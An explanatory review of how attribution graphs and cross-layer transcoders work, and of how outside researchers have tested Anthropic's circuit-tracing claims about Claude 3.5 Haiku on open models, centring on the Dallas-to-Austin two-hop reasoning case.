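# Outside Tests of Attribution-Graph and Circuit-Tracing Claims about Language Models

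## How attribution graphs work and what they were used to claim

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model gets from a particular prompt to a particular next word. Its nodes stand for things the model appears to represent internally, such as the idea of Texas or the last digit of a sum, and its arrows show the effect of one node on another. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explained how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model that Anthropic had released in October 2024.

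On the same day, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presented the results to the general public as the first views through a kind of "AI microscope". According to this account, Claude picks a rhyme before it writes the line that ends in it, and answers some questions through an intermediate step that does not appear in the text.

Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, the numbers that define the network. Outsiders can read the published graphs, but they cannot compute new ones or change something inside Claude to see whether its answer changes. So researchers have mostly tested Anthropic's claims about Claude's thinking indirectly, by rebuilding the method for models with public weights and checking the same claims there. What such a test can show depends on how a graph is made, particularly on which steps are exact and which involve approximation or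 someone's judgement.

### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It writes a passage by picking one of these tokens, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Claude and the open models that outsiders study are transformers, which are networks that turn each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revise these vectors in a series of layers.

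Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. A set of attention heads works out, for each position, how much to draw from each earlier one (the attention pattern) and copies information across in those proportions. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, then processes each position separately by passing its vector through a large bank of neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, whose method Anthropic's team extended, write one layer as two additions:

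$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The plus signs mean that each part adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because everything accumulates in it, a late layer can read an early layer's output directly. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into one score per possible token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

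Examining neurons one at a time mostly fails to explain how a language model works, because neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. It is also hard to trace how one concept affects another through neurons. A neuron adds up its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to the total, so the effect of any one input depends on all the others. An earlier concept's contribution to a later one through an MLP therefore can't be expressed as a fixed number.

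### Transcoders and the replacement model

A transcoder gets round both difficulties. It is a separate network that researchers train to reproduce what one MLP layer does, with the constraint that only a few of its units may be active at a time. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues, an encoder turns the MLP's input $x$ into a list of activations $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ into an imitation of the MLP's output:

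$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one feature, a learned direction in the model's internal activity that tends to respond to one recognisable concept. The feature's row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the pattern it looks for in the residual stream, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the pattern it writes back, scaled by its activation. Training minimises

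$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

where the first term penalises a bad imitation, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the trade between them. Turn $\lambda$ up and fewer features fire, which makes each prompt easier to read and the imitation worse.

Dunefsky and colleagues judged by hand whether transcoder features are easier to interpret than those of a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that reconstructs a layer's activity instead of imitating its computation. They mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 autoencoder features from Pythia-410M, a small open model, and read the passages that activated each one most, without knowing which kind it was. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features, a possible one in 8 and none in 1. For the autoencoder, the counts were 38, 8 and 4. The strongest activations are the most favorable evidence,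 though, and a feature may fit its pattern much less well when it is only weakly active.

Anthropic's papers use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder or CLT. Its features read the residual stream at one layer but may write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The imitation of the MLP at layer $\ell$ therefore adds up contributions from all features at or before it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

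Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. Models often amplify the same information layer after layer, which per-layer transcoders represent as a chain of near-identical features. A CLT can replace the chain with one feature. For the same analogy prompt about capital cities, on an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path from input to output of 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. The original network may well take the longer route, which raises the question of whether the replacement model computes the way the original does. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

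The replacement model uses transcoder outputs in place of all the MLPs and leaves attention unchanged. It is a rather poor copy of the original because small errors compound from layer to layer. For the 18-layer model, with a CLT of 10 million features, its top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The team left out easy cases, keeping only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

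For that reason, the graphs describe a more closely fitted local replacement model, which researchers build separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between the MLP's actual output and the transcoder's output at every layer and position. They add this difference back in as a constant, called the error term. They also record the attention patterns and the scaling factors that keep the model's vectors in range, and freeze both at the recorded values. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, however bad the transcoder is, because the error terms correct any mismatch. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

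### From the local replacement model to a graph

The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and error nodes, which hold the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. An arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, the source's activation times a linear weight. For two per-layer transcoder features at the same token, and leaving aside routes through attention, $w$ is just the dot product of what the earlier feature writes and what the later one looks for. When information travels between positions, $w$ also includes the frozen attention heads that carry it, and for a cross-layer feature it sums over all the layers written to in between. Freezing is what allows this. With the attention patterns and scaling factors held constant and the transcoders standing in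 for the MLPs, nothing nonlinear remains between one feature and the next, so the total input to any feature is exactly the sum of its incoming arrows.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for the word "Digital" has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes words starting with D, so it contributes 2 to that feature's input. If other features contribute 3 and an error node contributes 1, the total is 6, and the target feature fires if 6 exceeds its threshold. A sixth of its input then comes from the error node, which has no interpretation and no incoming arrows, so the graph can't trace that share any further back. Because attention is frozen, the graph also shows what an attention head carried from one word to another but not why the head attended there.

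Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with a prompt about a made-up organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, three paths start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through features that promote the right initial in the right place, and the paths meet at features that promote "DAG" itself. The word "National" has hardly any influence on the output, even though the acronym starts with N. They guess that it acts mainly by influencing attention, which the graph does not capture.

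Unpruned graphs are too big to read, with up to millions of arrows even for a short prompt. A pruning step scores each node by its total influence on the output, summed over every path between them, and drops the weakest. The score uses absolute values, so a node that makes the answer less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence and then the arrows responsible for about 98% of what remains, which removes roughly nine nodes in ten and all but one arrow in 500. They call the thresholds arbitrary. On another acronym prompt, raising the node threshold from 80% to 95% took the graph from 55 nodes to 236. Other teams set their own values. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which applies the method to how AI agents store and recall information, keeps the 4,096 most influential features and then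 prunes to 80% of the node influence and 95% of the arrow influence.

A person still has to interpret the remaining features. A researcher looks at the passages that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes, labels it, and groups features that seem to play the same role into a supernode. In the acronym graph, three features that respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts are grouped together because only the first letter matters there. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping and found no method that was good enough. Some groups include features that fit the label imperfectly. For example, a "Michael Jordan" group in another of their graphs includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player.

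The boxes in Anthropic's published diagrams, with names like "Texas" or "say Austin", are supernodes. The underlying calculations are exact for the stand-in model, but researchers choose the names, the groupings and which boxes to draw.

### Testing a graph by intervention

Since the graph describes a stand-in for the model, the researchers test its predictions on the original. Most of their experiments use steering, which means adding, boosting or suppressing a direction in the model's internal activity and watching how the output changes. In the acronym example, the graph has "Digital" features feeding "say D" features, so suppressing the "Digital" features in the original model should weaken the "say D" features and make DAG less likely, and it did. Suppressing the features for either Digital or Analytics also weakened a later group that promotes "DA", as the graph predicted.

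Activation patching is a related test that needs no learned features at all. One runs the model on two prompts, takes the internal activity from one run, puts it in the place of the corresponding activity in the other, and checks whether the output follows. The transplanted values are ones the model itself produced, which is an advantage over steering, where the experimenter picks the strength and can push the model into states it would never reach unaided. Anthropic's best-known experiments sit between the two, for instance replacing the features for one American state with features found on a prompt about another. (Anthropic's own term for its steering procedure is "constrained patching", although it often involves no second prompt.)

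In that procedure, the researchers choose a range of layers, calculate the MLP outputs in that range with the feature altered, hold them at those values, and run the rest of the model. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that direct effects on features inside the range must agree with the graph, because the same fixed weights produce both. Only the knock-on effects further along and the change in the final output can disagree with the graph, and they regard the output as the most important evidence.

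Even in interventions, the experimenter has some freedom. In the main acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues chose the end layer for each intervention that suppressed the answer most. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the output, so they used negative multiples of the features' normal values, in one case a factor of −5. They suspect that a single group of features captures only part of the real mechanism, and that the rest keeps working unless the intervention overcompensates. They may be right, but changing the answer with a large intervention shows only that the direction can control the answer, not that the model relies on it at normal strength.

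### What Anthropic claimed about Claude 3.5 Haiku

With graphs and interventions of this kind, Lindsey and colleagues made a series of claims about how Claude 3.5 Haiku works. Six of them have drawn outside interest:

- Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represents Texas and then uses it to reach Austin, while a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside.
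- When it writes a rhyming couplet, the model has candidate end words for the second line active before the line begins, and composes the line so as to arrive at one of them.
- It adds two-digit numbers along parallel routes, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit, and combines the results.
- Asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it uses largely the same features for the meaning and separate ones for the language of the answer.
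- Its default in conversation is to decline to answer, and features that respond to familiar names suppress that default.
- Given a calculation it cannot do and a hint about the result, it may work backwards from the hint and write down an intermediate step that fits.

The paper's other case studies include a medical diagnosis, refusals of harmful requests, a jailbreak, and a model that researchers trained to pursue a hidden goal.

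### What a graph is evidence for

One can read the acronym graph as any of three claims. The first is that, in the local replacement model for this one prompt, "Digital" features drive "say D" features, which drive the output. The second is that the original network gets to DAG by the same steps. The third is that the network spells out acronyms this way whatever the prompt. People easily confuse these claims, and each needs its own evidence.

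Interpreting the graph as a description of the stand-in model is close to arithmetic, and the sums can be checked without knowing how the original model behaves on other prompts. The interpretation can still mislead if the pruning removed something important or a label is wrong.

It is harder to show that the stand-in model matches the original. Identical outputs on the prompt are no evidence of a match, because the error terms guarantee them. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness to mean that the stand-in reaches its output by the same steps as the original, and they test for it by disturbing both models. Over 20 prompts on the 18-layer model, they switched off each feature in the graph and measured the effect on downstream features. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and effect in the real network was 0.72, which is decent. Agreement between the two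 models was reasonable one layer after a disturbance but got much worse over several layers, so long chains in a graph deserve less trust than short ones.

Showing how a model behaves in general requires many prompts, including ones nobody chose for being interesting. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs and write that they cannot guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. In the poetry study, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, and could not tell whether the model had failed to plan in the others or the transcoder had failed to pick the plan up. In its public post, Anthropic is less guarded and generalises the finding to Claude, writing that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead".

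Outsiders can test all three readings on open models. They can build the graph, intervene in the real network, and run a second method that shares none of the transcoder's assumptions, all on thousands of prompts. The results are only indirect evidence about Claude, but they are relevant because its graphs are built the same way. If graphs turned out to be misleading on open models, there would be little reason to trust them on Claude, which outsiders cannot inspect. Finding the same mechanisms in unrelated models would make the claims about Claude more plausible, and there is some sign of this. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the circuits for multi-step questions in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, look similar to those in Claude. When a small model doesn't show a mechanism, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may just lack the skill.

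### The authors' own caveats

Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and that the figure is hard to pin down. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves whether the insight was satisfying. The published examples all come from the prompts where the method succeeded.

One good case is enough to show that a mechanism occurs, so this selection does not undermine an existence proof, but it does distort the overall picture. The method finds chains of active features and has trouble with computations that run through attention or through features that have been switched off, so such cases tend to drop out before publication. The authors say their sample is biased by the limitations of their tools. If the published cases make Claude appear to reason through clean intermediate concepts, some of that impression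 may come from what a transcoder can capture.

The authors say that even their successful case studies cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the published diagrams are "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". The methods paper scores how much of a full or pruned graph runs through interpretable nodes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score the small diagrams they drew from these graphs, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as the features that register that a prompt is about mathematics. Readers therefore have no figure for how much of the model's answer a diagram accounts for.

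Feature labels are another weak point. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Each feature they found was active on only some of them, and larger transcoders produced narrower features. A label that fits on one prompt may therefore suggest a more general concept than the feature represents.

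The most basic caveat is that the graphs are hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues state that one cannot draw certain conclusions about Claude from them, and that confidence has to come from interventions in the original model. They fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions, and ran the validation experiments only after settling on a case, but they did not formally register their predictions in advance. According to Anthropic's post, the team expected to show that the model does not plan ahead when writing poetry, and found the opposite. That makes wishful reading of the first poetry graph less likely, but it does not reduce the risk of bias in the later choice of steering strengths.

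Lindsey and colleagues are also cautious about using the method for safety, the use that attracts much of the public interest in their work. If developers searched a model for dangerous reasoning and found none, Lindsey and colleagues would consider this only very modest evidence that the model is safe, because the current method could easily miss such reasoning.

The claims are hard to check because the method yields little on three prompts in four. An outsider who builds a graph for an open model and sees no two-step path, or no planned rhyme, can't tell whether the mechanism is absent or the prompt is one of those three. Reading a graph took Anthropic's researchers a few hours for a prompt of some tens of words, so settling the question by reading hundreds of graphs would take a very long time. A serious outside test needs transcoders for an open model, and either a way to score graphs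 without a human reader or a second method for comparison.

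## Open versions of the tools and who counts as an outside checker

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published guidance on building cross-layer transcoders, details of their pruning step and the code for their interactive diagrams. They did not release the transcoders for Claude or the software that trained them. Outsiders who wanted a graph of an open model had to write their own code for the attribution step and find or train transcoders for that model.

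### Public code

On 29 May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a free software library that builds attribution graphs for open models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as members of the Anthropic Fellows programme, which supports outside researchers. Their mentors were Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who are listed first on the two March papers. A separate organisation, Decode Research, built a version into its website Neuronpedia, where users can type a prompt and get a graph without writing code.

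The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) builds an attribution graph using a model and a set of transcoders that the user names. It runs the prompt, takes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability, and builds the graph backwards from them. The user then prunes the graph, labels and groups its features, and tests it by steering. Neuronpedia adds feature labels written by a language model. These labels save a lot of time, but someone who relies on them skips reading the examples, which Anthropic's researchers did themselves.

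EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released its own library, Attribute, at about the same time. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wrote a version for internal use. Its *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tried that version on a mechanism in GPT-2 Small that earlier work had already identified.

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint report, *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). They write that the new implementations reproduced many of the original findings, though with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces, and that small models' behaviours were often less "exciting" than Claude's. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) reports that four teams divided the work of training and comparing eleven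 kinds of transcoder.

Training cross-layer transcoders was still the hard part. In March 2026, Draye, Palit and colleagues released *CLT-Forge*, a library that covers every step from recording a model's activations to labelling the finished features. It uses circuit-tracer to build the attribution graphs.

### Which open models have transcoders

None of this software can draw a graph of a model without a set of transcoders for it. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes the largest single addition, a collection that Google DeepMind (2025) released for its Gemma-3 models in December 2025. The table combines that collection with the list on the package page for version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer*. Someone published that package from a copy of the main code repository, so the list may differ slightly from the maintainers' own. Sizes are in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters (also called weights).

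| Model (maker) | Sizes | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders | Who trained them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (Google) | 2B | Yes | Yes, in two sets, the larger with 2.5 million features | Google DeepMind (per-layer); Hanna and colleagues (cross-layer) |
| Gemma-3 (Google) | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Yes, all sizes | Only 270M and 1B | Google DeepMind |
| Qwen-3 (Alibaba) | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | Yes, all sizes | None listed | Hanna and colleagues |
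| Llama-3.2 (Meta) | 1B | Yes | Yes | Hanna and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 20B | None listed | Yes | Not stated; same hosting account as the Llama-3.2 sets |

The cross-layer entries for Gemma-3 come from Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*, and the library's page does not list them. Graphs for Gemma-3, the largest open model with transcoders, need a second, experimental mode of the library, which is slower, uses more memory and may lack some functions.

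Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders for Claude, but the table lists only per-layer transcoders for models between 2B and 20B parameters. An outside graph of a mid-sized model therefore differs from Anthropic's graphs in transcoder design as well as in the model. The transcoder sets are also smaller. Anthropic's largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku has twelve times as many features as the larger Gemma-2 set.

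Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, report that circuit-tracer can now load another type of per-layer transcoder, trained at Meta, and that Neuronpedia can use work by the research group OpenMOSS to draw graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that include nodes for attention.

### What it costs

Cost explains most of the gaps in the table. A per-layer transcoder imitates one layer, so a team can train the set piece by piece. With a cross-layer transcoder it has to train all the layers together, and because each feature needs a separate set of output weights for every layer it writes to, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Draye and colleagues put the number of weights at

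$$N = \left(\frac{L(L-1)}{2} + L\right) e\, d^2$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of the vector that the model keeps for each token, and $e$ is the number of features per entry of that vector. Llama-3.2 1B has 16 layers and vectors of length 2,048. With $e = 48$ the formula gives 27.4 billion weights, to imitate part of a model with about one billion. The transcoder that the team actually trained had $e = 32$, which comes to about 18 billion.

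Memory is the main obstacle. *The Circuits Research Landscape* reports that the weights could be stored in two bytes each, but that the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts them, became unstable unless its own records stayed at four bytes. The usual optimiser keeps two such records for every weight, which brings the total to ten bytes per weight, or about 180 GB for 18 billion weights. Draye and colleagues used H100 chips, which hold 80 GB each. They spread the features over eight chips and finished in about 17 and a half hours, the equivalent of nearly six days on one chip.

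The training data also takes up a lot of space, because it consists of the model's recorded activity at every layer. Recording this activity for one billion tokens in a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than 130 TB, according to the joint report. Draye and colleagues recorded about 300 million tokens and reduced roughly 20 TB to about 4 TB by rounding the numbers and compressing the files. EleutherAI's training library avoids storing the activity by recomputing it during training, but this prevents it from shuffling the data.

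Draye and colleagues believe they released the first open-source code to train a cross-layer transcoder on a model of this size. That claim is doubtful unless read narrowly, because by August 2025 others had already published cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2 1B and Gemma-2 2B, and EleutherAI had released a training library aimed at models of one to two billion parameters.

Using existing transcoders takes much less computing power than training new ones. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models, and the smallest cases run on Google's free notebooks. The experiments in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen's study of Qwen-3 models up to 14B, take about a day on one 140 GB GPU and need 3 TB of disk space.

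Long prompts are still a problem because the number of active features grows with the length of the text. When Neuronpedia added Qwen3-4B in August 2025, it limited prompts to 64 tokens, which is enough for a question about a state capital but far too short for the long reasoning that recent models write out.

A university group can therefore draw graphs on one rented chip but will rarely be able to make transcoders for a large model. Hanna and Ameisen could test only the behaviour of the 32B version of Qwen-3 because no transcoders existed for it. They kept to one model family to isolate the effect of size, and they add that the lack of transcoders for similarly capable models hinders comparisons across families.

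### Three things called replication

Outsiders cannot use any of these tools to check a graph of Claude. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, write that Anthropic's poetry findings "cannot be independently reproduced", because the model is proprietary and the method is complex. Open libraries have since made the method easier to use, but Claude is still closed. Outsiders can test whether the method works on another model, and whether a behaviour reported in Claude occurs in other models. People use the word "replication" for three different kinds of these tests.

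One kind of outside check is rerunning the code. Hanna and colleagues published their graph of how Gemma-2 2B completes a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan. Anyone can rebuild it on Neuronpedia, inspect the features and judge whether the labels fit. This would catch a slip or an overly generous reading, but not a fault in the transcoders, since the rerun uses the same ones. Rewriting the software from scratch, as EleutherAI and Goodfire did, is a somewhat better check, because two independently written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug.

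Finding the same mechanism in another model is more informative. Hanna and colleagues looked in Gemma-2 2B for the two-step route to Austin that Anthropic had reported in Claude. A positive result is evidence that the behaviour isn't peculiar to Claude. It is weaker evidence that the graphs describe the behaviour correctly, because both results come from the same kind of tool. If transcoders tend to turn a messy computation into a tidy chain of concepts, they would do so as readily in Gemma as in Claude, and the two graphs would agree because both were distorted in the same way.

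Some claims can't be tested this way yet. Hanna and Ameisen left out unfaithful reasoning, where a model writes steps it did not use, because Qwen-3 models of 14B and below struggle with tasks that complex.

Testing the claim by another method removes the worry about a shared distortion. Maar and colleagues, who use no transcoders, average a model's activity over many lines that end in one rhyme, subtract the average for another rhyme, and add the difference back in while the model writes to see whether the rhyme changes. This takes little enough computation that they could run it on 23 open models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) relies mainly on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as the coming rhyme, from the model's activity.

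A probe may find information that the model contains but never uses, as Hanna and Ameisen point out. Steering shows that a direction affects the output, but the version that Maar and colleagues use mostly concerns whole families of rhymes, so it provides little evidence about the particular intermediate steps in Anthropic's diagrams. Their study could support the claim that models plan rhymes even if Anthropic's graph of the planning were wrong in its details.

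### How independent the checkers are

Author lists and acknowledgements show that some of the people checking Anthropic's claims also helped make them. The overlap is greatest in the circuit-tracer paper, where three of the four authors, Piotrowski, Lindsey and Ameisen, list Anthropic as their affiliation. Its case studies on Gemma amount to the original team trying its method on a new model.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* is nearly as close to Anthropic. Hanna, of the University of Amsterdam, did the work as an Anthropic Fellow, and Ameisen was his only co-author. They used circuit-tracer and the transcoders made for it. Hanna also received support from OpenAI and Google.

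Four of the joint report's 18 authors (Lindsey, Ameisen, Joshua Batson and Callum McDougall) also signed Anthropic's methods paper. The five organisations were cooperating, and Lin, who runs Neuronpedia, writes that Anthropic spent significant time helping other groups implement the method properly. EleutherAI's library is separate software, and the joint report calls its release independent, but its developers knew the Anthropic team.

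Goodfire's GPT-2 study has no author in common with the methods paper. All seven of its authors did sign the joint report, though.

The steering study by Maar and colleagues has a looser link. McDougall, by then at Google DeepMind, co-wrote both this study and the methods paper. Another author, Neel Nanda, co-wrote the 2024 transcoder paper that Anthropic built on. The other two, Jim Maar and Denis Paperno, work at universities in Potsdam and Utrecht. Hanna and Ameisen thank Paperno and a "Jim Marr", presumably Maar, for "insightful conversations", so the two teams studying rhyme had talked to each other.

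CLT-Forge is the clearest case of a team with no tie to Anthropic. Its eleven authors come from institutions such as the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen and the University of Toronto, and none lists an Anthropic affiliation. Their funders include the German research ministry and several philanthropies. But the team calculates its graphs with circuit-tracer, which was developed by people connected to Anthropic.

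A checker's ties to the method's developers aren't a reason to dismiss a result. People who know the method well are less likely to get a negative result by setting it up badly, which matters when a planned rhyme fails to appear. Checkers with such ties have also reported unflattering findings. Hanna and Ameisen report that Qwen models seldom plan far ahead when they write couplets, and according to the joint report, error nodes often block the part of a graph that researchers want to trace.

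The method leaves the choice of prompts, labels and steering strengths to the researcher's judgement. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, set their steering strengths for the couplets by manual search. This is a risk because close colleagues are likely to make similar choices and find the same interpretations natural. Public code and data reduce the risk because a sceptic can change the choices and rerun the experiment.

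Sharing tools can make a check less independent than sharing an author does. An unaffiliated team that runs circuit-tracer with the Fellows' transcoders inherits any flaws in them. Maar and colleagues' study avoids those flaws, even though McDougall is an author, so it is the stronger test of whether planned rhymes are an artefact of transcoders.

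## Two-hop reasoning: from Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues begin their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person who hasn't memorised the answer works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas. Researchers call these two steps hops and the unstated fact in the middle the bridge. The model may go through the bridge internally. Or it may have memorised the answer without needing the bridge, because Dallas, Austin and the word "capital" appeared together so often in its training text.

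### The claim about Claude

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas feed a group of Texas features. Features for the word "capital" feed a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. Texas and "say a capital" both feed a "say Austin" group, which promotes the answer. Another path runs from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. An outside test that finds a shortcut in another model is therefore consistent with the two-hop claim, and only a test that finds no working middle step would count against it.

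They checked the graph on the original model by clamping one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model answer with something other than a capital.

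The researchers also replaced the middle fact, Texas. Their graph for the same question about Oakland had California features where the Dallas graph had Texas ones. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements worked too, but some places that are not U.S. states needed their features activated more strongly. The team suggests that these features fit less naturally into a mechanism for states.

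### Telling a middle step from a shortcut

The swap leaves open how much of the answer normally depends on the Texas features. A toy model of the Dallas prompt, with invented numbers, makes clear which experiments can settle that. Suppose the scores of the two possible answers are

$$\text{score(Austin)} = p\,t + q, \qquad \text{score(Sacramento)} = p\,c$$

where $t$ is how strongly the model represents Texas (normally 1), $c$ is how strongly it represents California (normally 0), $p$ is the weight of the route through the state, and $q$ is the contribution of the direct path from Dallas. The table compares three versions of the model, all of which give Austin a score of 9 on the untouched prompt.

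| Experiment | Bridge only ($p=9$, $q=0$) | Shortcut only ($p=0$, $q=9$) | Both ($p=4$, $q=5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove Texas ($t=0$) | Austin 0 | Austin 9 | Austin 5 |
| Push Texas to its negative ($t=-1$) | Austin −9 | Austin 9 | Austin 1 |
| Swap in California at normal strength ($t=0$, $c=1$) | Sacramento 9, Austin 0 | Austin 9, Sacramento 0 | Austin 5, Sacramento 4 |
| Swap in California at four times normal strength ($t=0$, $c=4$) | Sacramento 36, Austin 0 | Austin 9, Sacramento 0 | Sacramento 16, Austin 5 |

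If the model had only the shortcut, changing Texas would have no effect, so any successful swap rules that version out. Distinguishing a pure bridge from a mixture takes a weaker intervention, because at four times normal strength the mixture behaves just like a pure bridge. In the mixed version, the answer flips from Austin to Sacramento only once $c$ exceeds $q/p$, which here is 1.25, so the strength at which it flips would measure how much the shortcut contributes. Pushing Texas below zero can also hide the shortcut. If some other word scored 3, it would beat Austin in the mixed version even though the shortcut is intact.

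Reading "Texas" from the model's activity can't distinguish the three versions, since the model may never use that information. Suppressing Dallas can't either, since both routes start there. Real networks don't combine their routes by simple addition, but the same limits apply to the experiments on Claude. They rule out a pure shortcut but don't measure how much of the answer comes through Texas.

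### The same kind of graph for Gemma-2 2B

In the joint report of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues describe a graph of Gemma-2 2B for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Texas features activate first, followed by "say Austin" features, and shortcut paths also run directly from Dallas to Austin. Both the two-step route and the shortcut match the claim about Claude, in a model that the report calls relatively weak. The report gives no figures for how much each route contributes to the answer.

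The different wording makes the match somewhat more informative. In Anthropic's prompt, "capital of the state" comes before Dallas, so the model can start retrieving a capital as soon as it processes the city's name. The Gemma prompt doesn't specify what to find until after Dallas. A Texas step that appears in both orders is less likely to be a quirk of one sentence.

Someone still had to name and group the features by hand. Birardi, of the Italian company Orma Lab, and Paulo, of EleutherAI, automated that step. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used Gemma-2 2B with the larger of its two public cross-layer transcoders. For each prompt, a language model writes four or five related sentences, such as "A state in the United States is Texas", and the program records where each feature fires in them. Fixed rules then assign the feature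 a role:

- A feature that peaks on the same word every time is a detector for that word.
- A feature that peaks on several related words stands for a concept.
- A feature that fires diffusely represents a relationship.
- A feature in the later layers that peaks on small words like "is" or "the" is a "say" feature for the meaningful word next to them.

One feature in layer 20, for example, fired on "is" in the Dallas prompt and looked like a detector for that word. In the related sentences it also fired on "the" and "as" leading up to "capital", so the rules labelled it "say capital".

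On the Dallas graph, the rules sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, including Dallas, Texas, Austin and "say Austin". The resulting graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A person had earlier grouped 21 features of the same graph by hand, and that version scored 0.70 and 0.30. The automatic version keeps more than twenty times as many features, which probably explains much of the difference.

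To check the labels, Birardi and Paulo swapped one state for another. They suppressed the features that the program had linked to the original state, city and capital, boosted those of the target, and counted a success if the model then named the target's capital. Only the Dallas graph had human labels, so they first used Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source:

| Which target features they boosted | Successful switches to Austin |
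|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 |
| Groups labelled by a person | 38 of 49 |
| The most influential features, ignoring labels | 6 of 49 |
| Random features | 0 of 49 |

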